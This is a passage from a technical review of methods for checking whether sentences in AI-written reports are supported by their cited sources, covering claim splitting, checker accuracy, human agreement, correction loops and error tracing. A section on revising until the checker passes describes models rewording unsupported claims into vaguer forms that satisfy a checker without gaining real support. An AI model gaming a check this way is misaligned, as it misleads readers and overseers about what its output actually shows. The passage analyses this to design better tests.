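Suppose the hospital database also holds the minutes of a board meeting: "The board approved a pay rise for nurses in March 2025 and withdrew it in April." A draft reads: "The hospital employed 412 nurses in 2024. That number fell by 10% the following year, partly because of low pay, and the board has approved a pay rise." The second sentence cites records 1, 2 and 3 and the minutes. The three records give the two headcounts and the share of leavers who named pay as a reason. A full check has seven steps.

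1. **Split the text into sentences.** A program looks for full stops and similar marks. Abbreviations and bullet points can mislead it.
2. **Decide which sentences need a citation.** The sentence about the fall does, because it reports facts. "The next section covers waiting times" doesn't.
3. **Restore missing context.** A checker that reads one sentence at a time can't know what "that number" or "the following year" means. A model therefore rewrites the sentence: "The number of nurses at the hospital fell by 10% from 2024 to 2025, partly because of low pay, and the hospital's board has approved a pay rise for nurses." The draft never said who would get the rise, so the rewrite already contains a guess.
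4. **Break the sentence into claims.** This sentence has three.
5. **Select evidence.** A program or a model picks out the parts of the cited records that bear on each claim.
6. **Decide entailment.** The checker compares each claim with its evidence.
7. **Combine the verdicts.** The sentence passes only if all of its claims pass.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The number of nurses at the hospital fell by 10% from 2024 to 2025 | Records 1 and 2 | Supported, after some arithmetic |
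| Low pay was part of the reason for the fall | Record 3 | Not supported |
| The hospital's board has approved a pay rise for nurses | Minutes | Not supported, because the board withdrew the rise |

An early mistake can change the result. If the evidence step returns only the first half of the minutes, the claim about the pay rise passes. The sentence still fails under the strict rule in step 7, but it would pass under a majority rule because two of its three claims pass. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a program for splitting claims, gives both rules for the same experiment, so it is unclear which one produced its results. Only the strict rule fits the definition of citation recall.

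Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson published in 2025, uses a language model for steps 2 to 4. It drops sentences that contain nothing to verify. If the surrounding text doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means, it extracts no claim from that sentence, which avoids guesses like the one about who gets the rise. Their later program, VeriTrail, reuses Claimify's splitting step and searches for evidence with the resulting parts of a claim. It then gives one verdict on the whole claim, so it needs no rule for combining verdicts. That verdict can be "inconclusive" if the source is ambiguous or contradicts itself.

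### Three kinds of checker

AlignScore, from 2023, is a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Its larger version has 355 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a general language model. It cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence against every chunk and keeps the best score. For a text with several sentences, it averages the results:

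score = average over sentences i of maxⱼ a(cⱼ, sᵢ)

Here a(cⱼ, sᵢ) is the model's score for how well chunk j supports sentence i. The method can handle a source of any length, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of chunks. But a single chunk has to support the whole sentence, so if the two headcounts are in different chunks, neither chunk shows a fall of 10%. To find errors, a pipeline should check each sentence's score rather than the average, because a paragraph with nine supported sentences and one invented one can still average about 0.9.

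Models like AlignScore are trained mostly on existing datasets, which contain few of the subtle errors that language models make. *MiniCheck* (2024) therefore trains small models on errors created for training. In some of its examples, a claim depends on two sentences of a document, and deleting either one leaves the claim unsupported. The paper reports that MiniCheck is about as accurate as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. MiniCheck can also read a long source in chunks and keep the highest score, but this again causes problems when the evidence is spread over several chunks.

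An LLM judge needs no special training, and it can read as much of the source as its context window holds. It can therefore combine records, do simple arithmetic and explain its verdict. It is also the most expensive of the three, especially if the pipeline calls it separately for every claim.

### Scores on labelled examples

*AttributionBench* (2024) combined several datasets of statements, cited passages and human verdicts. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a *macro F1* of about 80%. This measure averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, so a checker can't score well by marking every statement as supported. An analysis of more than 300 errors found that most occurred because the model missed fine details or because of a flaw in the test, which gave the model different information from the human annotators.

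*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 datasets for such faults. A model first removed statements that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't say what "this" is. About 42% of the examples were removed, which suggests that the context step often goes wrong or is skipped. The filter was deliberately strict, so the true share of unverifiable statements is probably lower.

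Four language models then checked the remaining 1,749 statements. Two of the researchers reviewed the 344 cases where at least one model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that a further model found sound. The original label was wrong in 117 of these cases, the case was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. The table shows macro F1 before and after the researchers corrected the labels and set the ambiguous cases aside.

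| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine checkers. Seo and colleagues are surely right that bad labels can distort a ranking, but their method may also distort it in the opposite direction. The ambiguous cases are ones where a language model had disagreed with the label. Other language models tend to make the same choices, so removing these cases helps them more than it helps MiniCheck. This probably also explains o1's score of 9.4, which is far worse than random guessing. The researchers excluded the four models that had picked out the cases from the ranking, but the effect remains if other models make the same errors.

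Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of almost every language model tested. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1 reached 88.7, the best score in the study. The examples also made the models stricter. Among statements where the ambiguity lay in the wording, o1 accepted 81% without the examples and 55% with them. Because a judge's treatment of borderline sentences depends a good deal on its prompt, a pipeline's designer should include examples of the borderline cases that matter for the report.

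Newer models have overtaken all of these, so current judges will probably score higher on clear cases. But they won't settle the ambiguous cases, where the two best models tested agreed with each other only 69% of the time, compared with 85% on the rest.

### How far people agree

Human annotators make mistakes too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 annotators labelled sentences against long source texts. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, agreeing pairs would be right at least 92% of the time, so people seem to share some of their errors, as models do.

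These rates limit what a checker's score can mean. Suppose one such annotator labels every sentence as supported or unsupported, and the checker's errors are independent of the annotator's. A perfect checker would then agree with the labels only 77% of the time, and a checker that is right 90% of the time would agree about 72% of the time, so a ten-point gap in accuracy would shrink to about five points in the scores. A score of 80% against these labels would suggest that the checker had learned the annotator's habits.

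Agreement is even lower on hard cases. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the two people who inspected each disputed case agreed only 52% of the time in the first round, and they needed about four minutes per case. At that rate, a person would need almost 27 hours to check a report with 400 claims, though most claims in a report should be easier than these.

### The TREC comparisons

The largest comparison of human and model verdicts on cited answers comes from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Trained NIST judges and GPT-4o each decided whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. On 22 of the questions, the human judges decided without seeing GPT-4o's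 verdicts. The table breaks down the 6,742 pairs of verdicts, with four of the cells derived from the published totals.

| Human verdict | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| No support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

The verdicts match in 56% of cases. Two judges who assigned the three verdicts at random, in the same proportions, would match in 34%. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is about 0.33 here. Much of the disagreement concerns partial support. Citation recall depends only on whether support is full, and on that question the verdicts match in 74% of cases.

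GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human judges, giving a higher verdict than they did in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. The judges agreed on about two thirds of the sentences it rated fully supported.

The 56% understates how good GPT-4o was. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 of the disputed sentences afresh. For the questions in the table, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31% of the time. With only one extra person, it is hard to say how much the 56% understates GPT-4o's performance. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often, but this is weak evidence because models make similar mistakes. Some of the human verdicts were plainly wrong. One judge found no support for a statement that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. In general,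 judges overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage.

On the other 14 questions, the judges saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The questions were different, so seeing the verdict may not explain the whole rise. In 6.3% of all pairs, the judges still found no support where GPT-4o had found full support, compared with 5.9% in the table. But reviewers who see the model's verdict may agree with it more often than they otherwise would, so a pipeline that shows it to them could overestimate how often the model is right.

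Errors on single sentences partly cancel out when comparing whole systems. Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 systems by human verdicts and again by GPT-4o's. The two rankings put about nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order (*Kendall's tau* above 0.79). GPT-4o was therefore good enough to judge which of two pipelines cites better, but much less reliable for deciding which sentence to delete.

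To save money, both kinds of judge read only the first passage each sentence cited. So a sentence that needs two passages to support it, like the one about the fall in nurse numbers, could at best be rated partially supported.

The 2025 round used longer questions, limited answers to 400 words, and used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the judge. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found that the model and human judges agreed closely on the ranking of systems but less closely on individual questions. A sister track asked for reports of 2,000 and 10,000 characters. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), people annotated the short reports without help from a model, and an automatic system judged the long ones using material that people had prepared.

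Agreement between two automatic judges cannot replace human labels. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama 3.1 judge of citation support with official scores from Llama 3.3. Both used the same support prompt, but tau was only 0.47, meaning that they ordered about 73% of pairs the same way. The researchers attributed the difference to the model version and how each method combined its verdicts.

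### When splitting sentences helps

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims should stop a checker from passing the whole sentence just because most of it is right. *CREDENCE* says that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same fault in claims that its program had not fully split.

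Splitting statements into claims brings uneven gains. *MiniCheck* found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for small checkers, while splitting multiplied the cost by two to four because each statement contained that many claims. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) explains such results as a trade-off between the accuracy gained from simpler claims and the noise that splitting adds.

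Some of the noise comes from the strict rule that a sentence passes only if every claim in it passes. If a checker passes 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will pass only 81% of supported sentences that contain four claims. Splitting the text into claims can also introduce errors. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a checker for veterinary answers, inspected 120 split passages and found problems in 11. Five had slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete and two had left a word such as "it" unexplained. None contained an invented claim, and the effect on the final score was small.

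*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared two ways of supplying evidence for checking claims that had been split into parts. When each part came with its own evidence, macro F1 rose by about six points on one dataset. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by almost seven points.

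Splitting numerical claims into smaller parts helped in one study and hurt in another. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved macro F1 by 31.6%, although some of the parts were too small to judge. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made the results worse because some of the sub-questions drew the model towards side issues. That model already reasoned through each claim several times and covered its different aspects, so it had less to gain from splitting.

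For a report, it seems sensible to split sentences that clearly make several claims and search for evidence for each claim separately. The checker should also see the original sentence so that it can detect when a split has changed the meaning.

### Where checkers go wrong

Of the 68 model errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed, 47% came from missing a detail in the statement and 37% from misreading the evidence. Overgeneralising accounted for 9% and numerical errors for 7%. GPT-4o's mistakes at TREC fit this pattern. It sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, treated police and security specialists as the same, or rated a sentence as partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage.

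Small checkers are weakest when a claim depends on more than one piece of text. On Hover, a dataset of claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 scored 85.3. Better training data can narrow the gap. Seo and colleagues built claims from chains of linked facts, then made some of them false by removing a supporting document or altering a detail. Training on these examples raised a small model's score on Hover from 75.6 to 81.0.

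**Numbers and units.** The gap was larger on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, where MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Rounding also causes disputes, such as whether 1000.3 in a source supports 1000 in a statement. *QuanTemp* found that comparisons between quantities were especially hard to check. A pipeline can avoid some of these errors by doing the arithmetic in code and giving the checker the row labels, units and dates.

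**Causes and hedges.** One TREC answer called an age difference "a significant factor" in a breakup. The passage quotes an unnamed source saying that one partner "could feel the age difference". The human judge rated the item fully supported, while GPT-4o rated it partially supported, which seems closer to the truth. But GPT-4o may have given the lower rating because of a second sentence in the item, about other relationships, which the first step should have split off. Dropped hedges pose a similar problem, since "pay drove nurses away" shares almost every word with "pay may have driven nurses away". Neither Seo and colleagues nor Thakur and colleagues count causal wording or hedges separately. A pipeline's designer can test for both by deleting "may" from supported sentences or changing "after" to "because of", then counting how many the checker still passes.

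Seo and colleagues found that the most common kind of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect wording in the source, which accounted for 38% of ambiguous cases. For instance, a document may give only a surname while the statement gives the full name.

**Background knowledge.** Another 20% of the ambiguous cases depended on knowledge from outside the document. In one, a model used the fact that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United to accept a statement that a reader without that knowledge might reject. A TREC judge rated a sentence about Taylor Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported although the passage didn't support it, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that human judges, too, sometimes rely on memory. The citation is wrong in such cases, even though the sentence may well be true.

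### Judging a whole report at once

A sentence-level checker can't assess whether a report is well organised or answers the question. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested whether LLM judges can assess these qualities. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains research reports, surveys, medical reviews and other long texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens. For most of these texts, they checked whether the judge preferred the same one as human experts did.

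The best judge, Qwen3-Max with reference material, was right 67% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations of model and instructions was 56%, and choosing at random between two texts would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 averaged at most 53% with any set of instructions, so a strong general model isn't necessarily a good judge of long texts.

Accuracy fell with length on some datasets but not on others, so length alone didn't explain the failures. In one case, the user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o mini changed its choice 79% of the time, compared with 11% for Kimi K2.6.

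Detailed grading criteria raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but lowered it on the medical reviews. Reference material helped most when the judge had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct, raising accuracy from 55% to 82%. Of the six tasks, this is the closest to checking a sentence against its source, because the judge compares a specific answer with a specific text.

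## Experiments on correcting sentences that fail a check

A checker's flag shows that a sentence has a problem but not how to fix it. Suppose the hospital draft reads: "Nurse numbers fell 10% between 2024 and 2025 because of low pay. The hospital will therefore keep losing nurses until it raises wages." The records support the fall but not the cause, so the first sentence fails the check. The pipeline can handle this in six ways.

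| Option | Effect on coverage | Effect on neighbouring sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | The report loses the fall as well as the cause | "Therefore" no longer follows from anything |
| Weaken it to "Nurse numbers fell 10%" | The report keeps the fall | The next sentence still assumes that pay was the cause |
| Replace the citation | None | None, but this works only if another record supports the sentence, and here none does |
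| Search again | May grow, for example if the search finds a survey of nurses who left | None, unless the new record contradicts the draft |
| Rewrite the section | May grow or shrink | Can fix the next sentence, but can also damage sound ones |
| Pass it to a person | None until the person decides | The person can correct both sentences |

At the lenient setting described earlier, a checker raises about 41 flags in a report with 400 claims. Reviewing them all would take a person nearly three hours at four minutes each, the time Seo and colleagues needed for disputed cases.

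*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) has a model search for evidence on each important claim. The model keeps the claim if the evidence supports it, corrects it if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise qualifies or removes it. Searching before deleting saves true claims that had the wrong citation. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) weakens text one fact at a time, with a model either removing each doubtful detail or replacing it with something less specific.

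### RARR: support and preservation

An early method for correcting finished text comes from Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*. It has four steps:

1. A model writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs evidence.
2. A program searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant snippet.
3. The model decides whether the snippet and the passage give the same answer to the question.
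4. If they disagree, the model edits the passage to match the snippet and changes as little else as possible.

In one example from the model's prompt, a passage states that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives two hours, so the edit changes only the time.

An editor could get perfect support by replacing the whole passage with a retrieved document. The researchers therefore also measured *preservation*:

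preservation = 1 − (number of character edits / length of the original)

The score can't go below zero, and it is zero if people judge that the edit changed the passage's intended meaning. The table compares RARR with two other editors, EFEC and LaMDA, on a language model's answers to factual questions.

| | EFEC | LaMDA | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with full support, before and after | 35% → 48% | 18% → 30% | 35% → 43% |
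| Passages that kept their original intent | 16% | 26% | 90% |
| Preservation | 10% | 21% | 83% |

LaMDA starts lower because it collects its own evidence. EFEC gained the most support, but often by shrinking a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept the text but left more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. Better editing was possible, since the researchers reached full support with a preservation score of 88% when they corrected 30 passages by hand.

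They also removed step 3, the check, so that the model edited the passage after every search. On factual questions, an automatic support score fell from 54.9 to 50.6. One passage said that a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef on ocean currents. The model changed this to ships' ballast water because a snippet described ballast water as a common route for invasive species. The check's benefit on factual questions can't come from extra editing, because removing the check led to more edits. On chains of reasoning, however, the score rose slightly without the check, from 45.1 to 46.9.

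RARR also shows how a correction can leave neighbouring sentences wrong. One passage said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand.

The wording of a search can also keep a pipeline from correcting an error. When the program searched for the sentence "California actually produces the most peaches", it found an article that supported the claim. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. A pipeline that searches again after a failed check should therefore use a neutral question, not the failed sentence.

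### Current loops and what their gains come from

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs on small open models, for organisations that can't send confidential documents to an outside company. A planner writes the outline, and a writer drafts one section at a time. A checker then splits the section into claims and retrieves five passages for each, and a small entailment model decides whether the passages support the claim. If at least 80% of the claims pass, the program accepts the section, so a section with 50 claims can pass with ten of them unsupported. If fewer pass, the program searches for more evidence on the failed claims and has a model revise them, for up to three rounds. The program gives the writer a summary of the accepted sections, so later sections build on corrected text.

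Singh tested the pipeline without the checker and the revisions. On financial documents, AlignScore fell from 78.5 to 74.2, and another entailment measure, SUMMAC, fell from 48.7 to 42.8. The drops on books and court cases were similar. These scores probably overstate the benefit, as the automatic score did in the ALCE experiment, because both measures use entailment models that work much like the checker. The full pipeline also did more searching and rewriting, and Singh didn't test the same amount of each without the checker's verdicts.

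Raising the pass mark from 80% to 90% improved the scores only a little. In legal texts it also caused needless revisions, because the entailment model rejected valid claims whose legal phrasing didn't appear in the retrieved passages.

The same question about extra effort applies to the loop in *CITADEL* (Seredensky, Iddings and Small). It was entered in DRAGUN, a TREC 2025 track that asked for reports of up to 250 words to help readers judge a news article. GPT-4.1 wrote a draft and then, in a separate role as critic, graded it from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including coverage, accuracy and citation quality. The critic also wrote follow-up questions, which other agents researched before the next draft. The loop stopped when all scores were perfect or it reached a round limit, so the final report could still have known faults.

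The system's average score was about twice the median for all participants. The loop also outscored the team's own baseline, which used a single round of searching and writing, according to NIST's *Runs*. Seredensky and colleagues credit the repeated critique and the follow-up questions for much of the gain. But the critic typically generated 20 to 40 questions over eight rounds, so the loop gathered far more evidence than the baseline. The track's scoring also rewards broad coverage.

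The critic's grades were also generous. In one published example, it gave a first draft with no citations 2 out of 5 for citation quality. One report repeated the urgent tone of an article that presented quantum computers as an immediate threat to Bitcoin, even though the searches had found passages saying there was no practical risk in the near term. The writer and the critic were the same model, so they may well have missed the same problems.

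*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of verification from the effect of extra work. MiroThinker-H1 adds two verifiers to the research agent MiroThinker-1.7. A *local verifier* makes the agent consider alternatives and gather feedback during the search. A *global verifier* reviews all the evidence, sends the agent back for more if there isn't enough, and picks the best-supported answer.

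On 295 hard questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the local verifier alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5%. The average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211, so the gain didn't come from taking more steps, though each step may have needed more computation. The questions favour the new system, because the researchers chose ones that MiroThinker-1.7 often got wrong.

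The gains on the full benchmark depend more clearly on computation. MiroThinker-1.7 scored 74.0, while MiroThinker-H1 scored 85.9 at 16 times the base amount of computation and 88.2 at 64 times. The researchers didn't report what MiroThinker-1.7 would score with as much computation, for example by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer.

Verification hardly improved long reports. On 50 research tasks, it raised factuality from 78.5 to 79.1 and report quality from 76.5 to 76.8. The global verifier compares whole attempts and picks one, which can work for a BrowseComp question because it has one short answer. But a report has hundreds of claims, and the attempt with the best evidence for one claim may be wrong about another.

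A smaller study, *ResearchLoop* (2026), tested a system with checkpoints for evidence and auditing. The share of unsupported claims was 8.4 percentage points lower than with a simpler workflow, but with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

A fairer test of any of these loops would add a control pipeline that does the same number of searches and rewrites but flags sentences at random. If the control's reports improved almost as much, most of the gain would come from the extra searching and rewriting, not from the checker's verdicts.

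### Damage from repeated editing

A model that corrects a sentence may also change text that was already right. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with 19 models and documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and fiction. Each edit was paired with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, a model split an account ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. The models completed ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, and a separate program for each field compared the result with the original. The table shows the percentage of the original that survived.

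| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Around 80% or more of the loss came from pairs of edits that each lost at least ten points, and the other pairs did almost no harm. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing is visibly missing.

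Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its overall score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, although the tools were basic.

These figures don't predict how much damage revision would do to a report. Newer models probably do better, and correcting a sentence is a smaller job than reorganising a ledger. Laban and colleagues found that local changes were easier than restructuring a whole document. But most of their documents had 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and many reports are longer.

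Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, had five deep research systems write reports and then revise them in response to simulated feedback. When the feedback asked for one missing piece of content, the systems added it more than 90% of the time, but they also lost or weakened about 31% of the points covered in the first version. When the feedback concerned only formatting, they lost or weakened 21%. An LLM judge graded both versions, so some of the apparent losses could be due to inconsistent grading.

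In most tests, the share of cited claims that had support also fell after revision. Perplexity's system had the worst result. When it was asked only to reflect on its report and revise it, the new version had no citations in 68% of cases. By the fourth version, the same system had kept only 66% of the changes that users had asked for.

The researchers also had a separate model make the revisions. With OpenAI's system, this cut the share of damaged points from about 30% to 11%. But the share of cited claims with support fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 22 without the separate model. Several of the systems ran on small models that are now old, and the feedback was to add material, not to correct unsupported claims.

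A pipeline can limit the damage by giving the model only the paragraph with the failed sentence. A program can then put the corrected paragraph back and reject any change to unflagged sentences. Correcting all the flagged sentences together should also help, since Chen, Li and colleagues found less damage when one message asked for several changes.

### Revising until the checker passes

A loop that revises a sentence until it passes gives the checker several chances to make a mistake. The lenient checker described earlier catches 70.8% of unsupported claims. Suppose no record supports a claim, and the model rewords it three times without fixing it. If each verdict is independent, the probability that at least one of the four versions passes is

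1 − 0.708⁴ ≈ 0.75.

With the strict checker, which catches 86.5%, the probability is still 44%. Real verdicts on similar wordings aren't independent, so the actual probability is probably lower. But a model that sees the checker's reasons can choose wording to suit them.

The wording may also become vaguer. "Nurse numbers fell because of low pay" might become "Low pay contributed to the fall" and then "Pay was a concern among leavers as nurse numbers fell". The last version could pass the check because the records mention both pay and the fall, but many readers would still conclude that pay was the cause.

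No published experiment appears to measure directly whether reports grow vaguer, or merely better suited to the checker, over rounds of revision. Related results suggest that this could happen. EFEC gained support by cutting text, and when Wang and colleagues trained a model to have every sentence supported, it learned to make fewer claims. Singh instructs the revising model to remove or weaken a claim if the evidence is insufficient, which is sensible but also gives the model an easy way to pass. The sample report in *RH-RAG* repeats general advice, such as taking time for yourself, almost word for word in several sections, but it is impossible to tell whether the checker contributed to this without the drafts from before revision.

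A direct test would be to save the draft from every round and count its claims, figures, names and dates. People who don't know which round a draft came from would then judge whether its claims have support. If the checker's scores rose while people's judgments stayed the same, the model would be learning to satisfy the checker.

Until someone runs such a test, a pipeline should limit the number of attempts, for example by deleting the claim or passing it to a person after two failed revisions. A different checker should do the final check, because the loop has already selected wording that the first checker accepts.

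### Checking after the last edit

A verdict applies only to the text the checker read. If a model then polishes the report, it can drop a "may", move a citation to the wrong sentence or add a comparison that no record supports. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific papers, therefore re-audits the changed content whenever a revision adds material such as a new citation, comparison or interpretation of a result. A revision fails if it restates an assumption as fact.

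Checking only the changed sentences takes less computation, but it misses errors like the one about Homer Simpson's fingers, where a correction made an unchanged sentence wrong. The final check should therefore cover both the changed sentences and any that depend on them, and a program should confirm that every citation still points to an existing record.

If a sentence fails the final check, rewriting it would require another check. Deleting it is safer, as long as the pipeline also deletes any sentence that refers to it.

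## Studies that trace errors to the stage that made them

Correcting individual sentences leaves the stage that keeps producing errors unchanged. If most unsupported claims come from careless notes, improving the note-taking prompt once may prevent more errors than revising every draft. Finding the weak stage requires tracing faulty claims back through the run. Two studies have done this in detail, and they at first appear to disagree about which stage causes the errors.

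### How VeriTrail searches backwards

Metropolitansky and Larson designed VeriTrail for pipelines in which several steps write new text. It needs a complete run, arranged as the graph described earlier, and a list of the report's claims, which Claimify extracts. It checks each claim separately.

1. VeriTrail starts with the texts that went directly into the report. From their numbered sentences, a model picks those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false.
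2. A model decides from this evidence whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. If there is no evidence, the claim counts as not fully supported.
3. The search moves back one step. After a supported or inconclusive verdict, it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. After an unsupported verdict, it goes back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
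4. The search ends when the only evidence left to follow is in source records, and the latest verdict then stands. It also ends if it runs out of texts or the claim fails *q* times in a row, and in both cases the claim is unsupported.

VeriTrail locates an error by finding the last check that the claim passed. It attributes the error to the stage that produced the texts used as evidence in that check.

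| Round | Texts checked | Relevant content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section draft | "Nurse numbers fell because of low pay" | Supported |
| 2 | Notes | 412 nurses in 2024, 371 in 2025; 38% of leavers named pay | Not supported |
| 3 | Source records | The same figures | Not supported |

If the draft supports a claim but the notes do not, VeriTrail attributes the error to drafting. If the claim fails the first check, against the draft, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final report. If the only verdicts before the failed check are inconclusive, VeriTrail cannot name a stage.

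With q = 1, the search would have stopped after round 2. Stopping earlier saves money, but if the model overlooks a relevant line in the notes, it rejects a supported claim without reading the records. A higher q gives each claim more rounds of checking, but also lets more unsupported claims through. The strict and lenient checkers in the earlier calculations were VeriTrail with q = 1 and q = 3.

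### VeriTrail's accuracy and mistakes

Metropolitansky and Larson found no dataset with both human verdicts on the final text and every intermediate output, so they made two. The first has 734 claims from summaries of 22 recent books. A model summarised each passage of a book, then summarised groups of summaries until one was left. Human annotators, some of them in earlier work, judged 14% of the claims unsupported.

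The second has 560 claims from answers that the program GraphRAG wrote to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG extracts people, organisations and other entities from the articles, groups related entities into communities and writes a report on each community. It then drafts partial answers from those reports and merges them. Here 26% of the claims were unsupported, although the five annotators often disagreed.

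The table gives macro F1. VeriTrail and the passage search both ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | Book summaries | News answers |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Search for the most similar source passages, then a verdict | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 62.2 | 72.1 |
| All the sources in one prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1 | 49.8 |

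The researchers picked the best settings for the passage search and MiniCheck after seeing the results, so the comparison if anything favours those two. VeriTrail's score was higher at q = 3, but on the news answers that setting caught only 56% of the unsupported claims, compared with 90% at q = 1.

VeriTrail's backward search helped on news, but it isn't the main reason for the system's accuracy on books. When the researchers kept the backward search but selected evidence by similarity of meaning, the scores on books fell below those of the ordinary passage search. The backward search is therefore mainly useful to a pipeline's designer for locating errors, and a cheaper checker could do some of the detection.

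With GPT-4o and q = 3, VeriTrail cost $1.20 per claim on the books and $2.12 on the news, slightly less than human annotation. Checking a report with 400 claims would therefore cost about $480 to $850, or $36 to $56 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and q = 1. The backward search keeps the cost down by skipping most of the graph. Each news question had a graph of about 114,000 texts, and VeriTrail checked around 1% of them even with q = 3.

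The researchers also read 60 of VeriTrail's mistakes on each dataset. When it marked an unsupported claim as supported, the model had usually drawn an invalid inference or overlooked part of the claim. In one case, it accepted that a character named Harry was another character's husband because the evidence described her looking forward to their reunion. In another, it accepted that NATO and its members had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence mentioned only the members.

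The model wrongly rejected claims for more varied reasons. One article reported a fall in Nike's clothing sales, with the heading "North America" several lines above the figure. The model selected the figure without the heading, then rejected the claim because the selected text didn't mention a region. When checking claims about the books, it sometimes failed to combine evidence from different parts of the story.

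### The stages VeriTrail identified

For the unsupported claims it caught, VeriTrail most often traced the error to a middle stage.

| Process | Stage | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | Summaries of single passages | 20% |
| | Summaries of those summaries | 47% |
| | Final summary | 32% |
| News answers | Entities and relationships extracted from passages | 15% |
| | Merged descriptions of entities and relationships | 9% |
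| | Community reports | 41% |
| | Partial answers | 13% |
| | Final answer | 22% |

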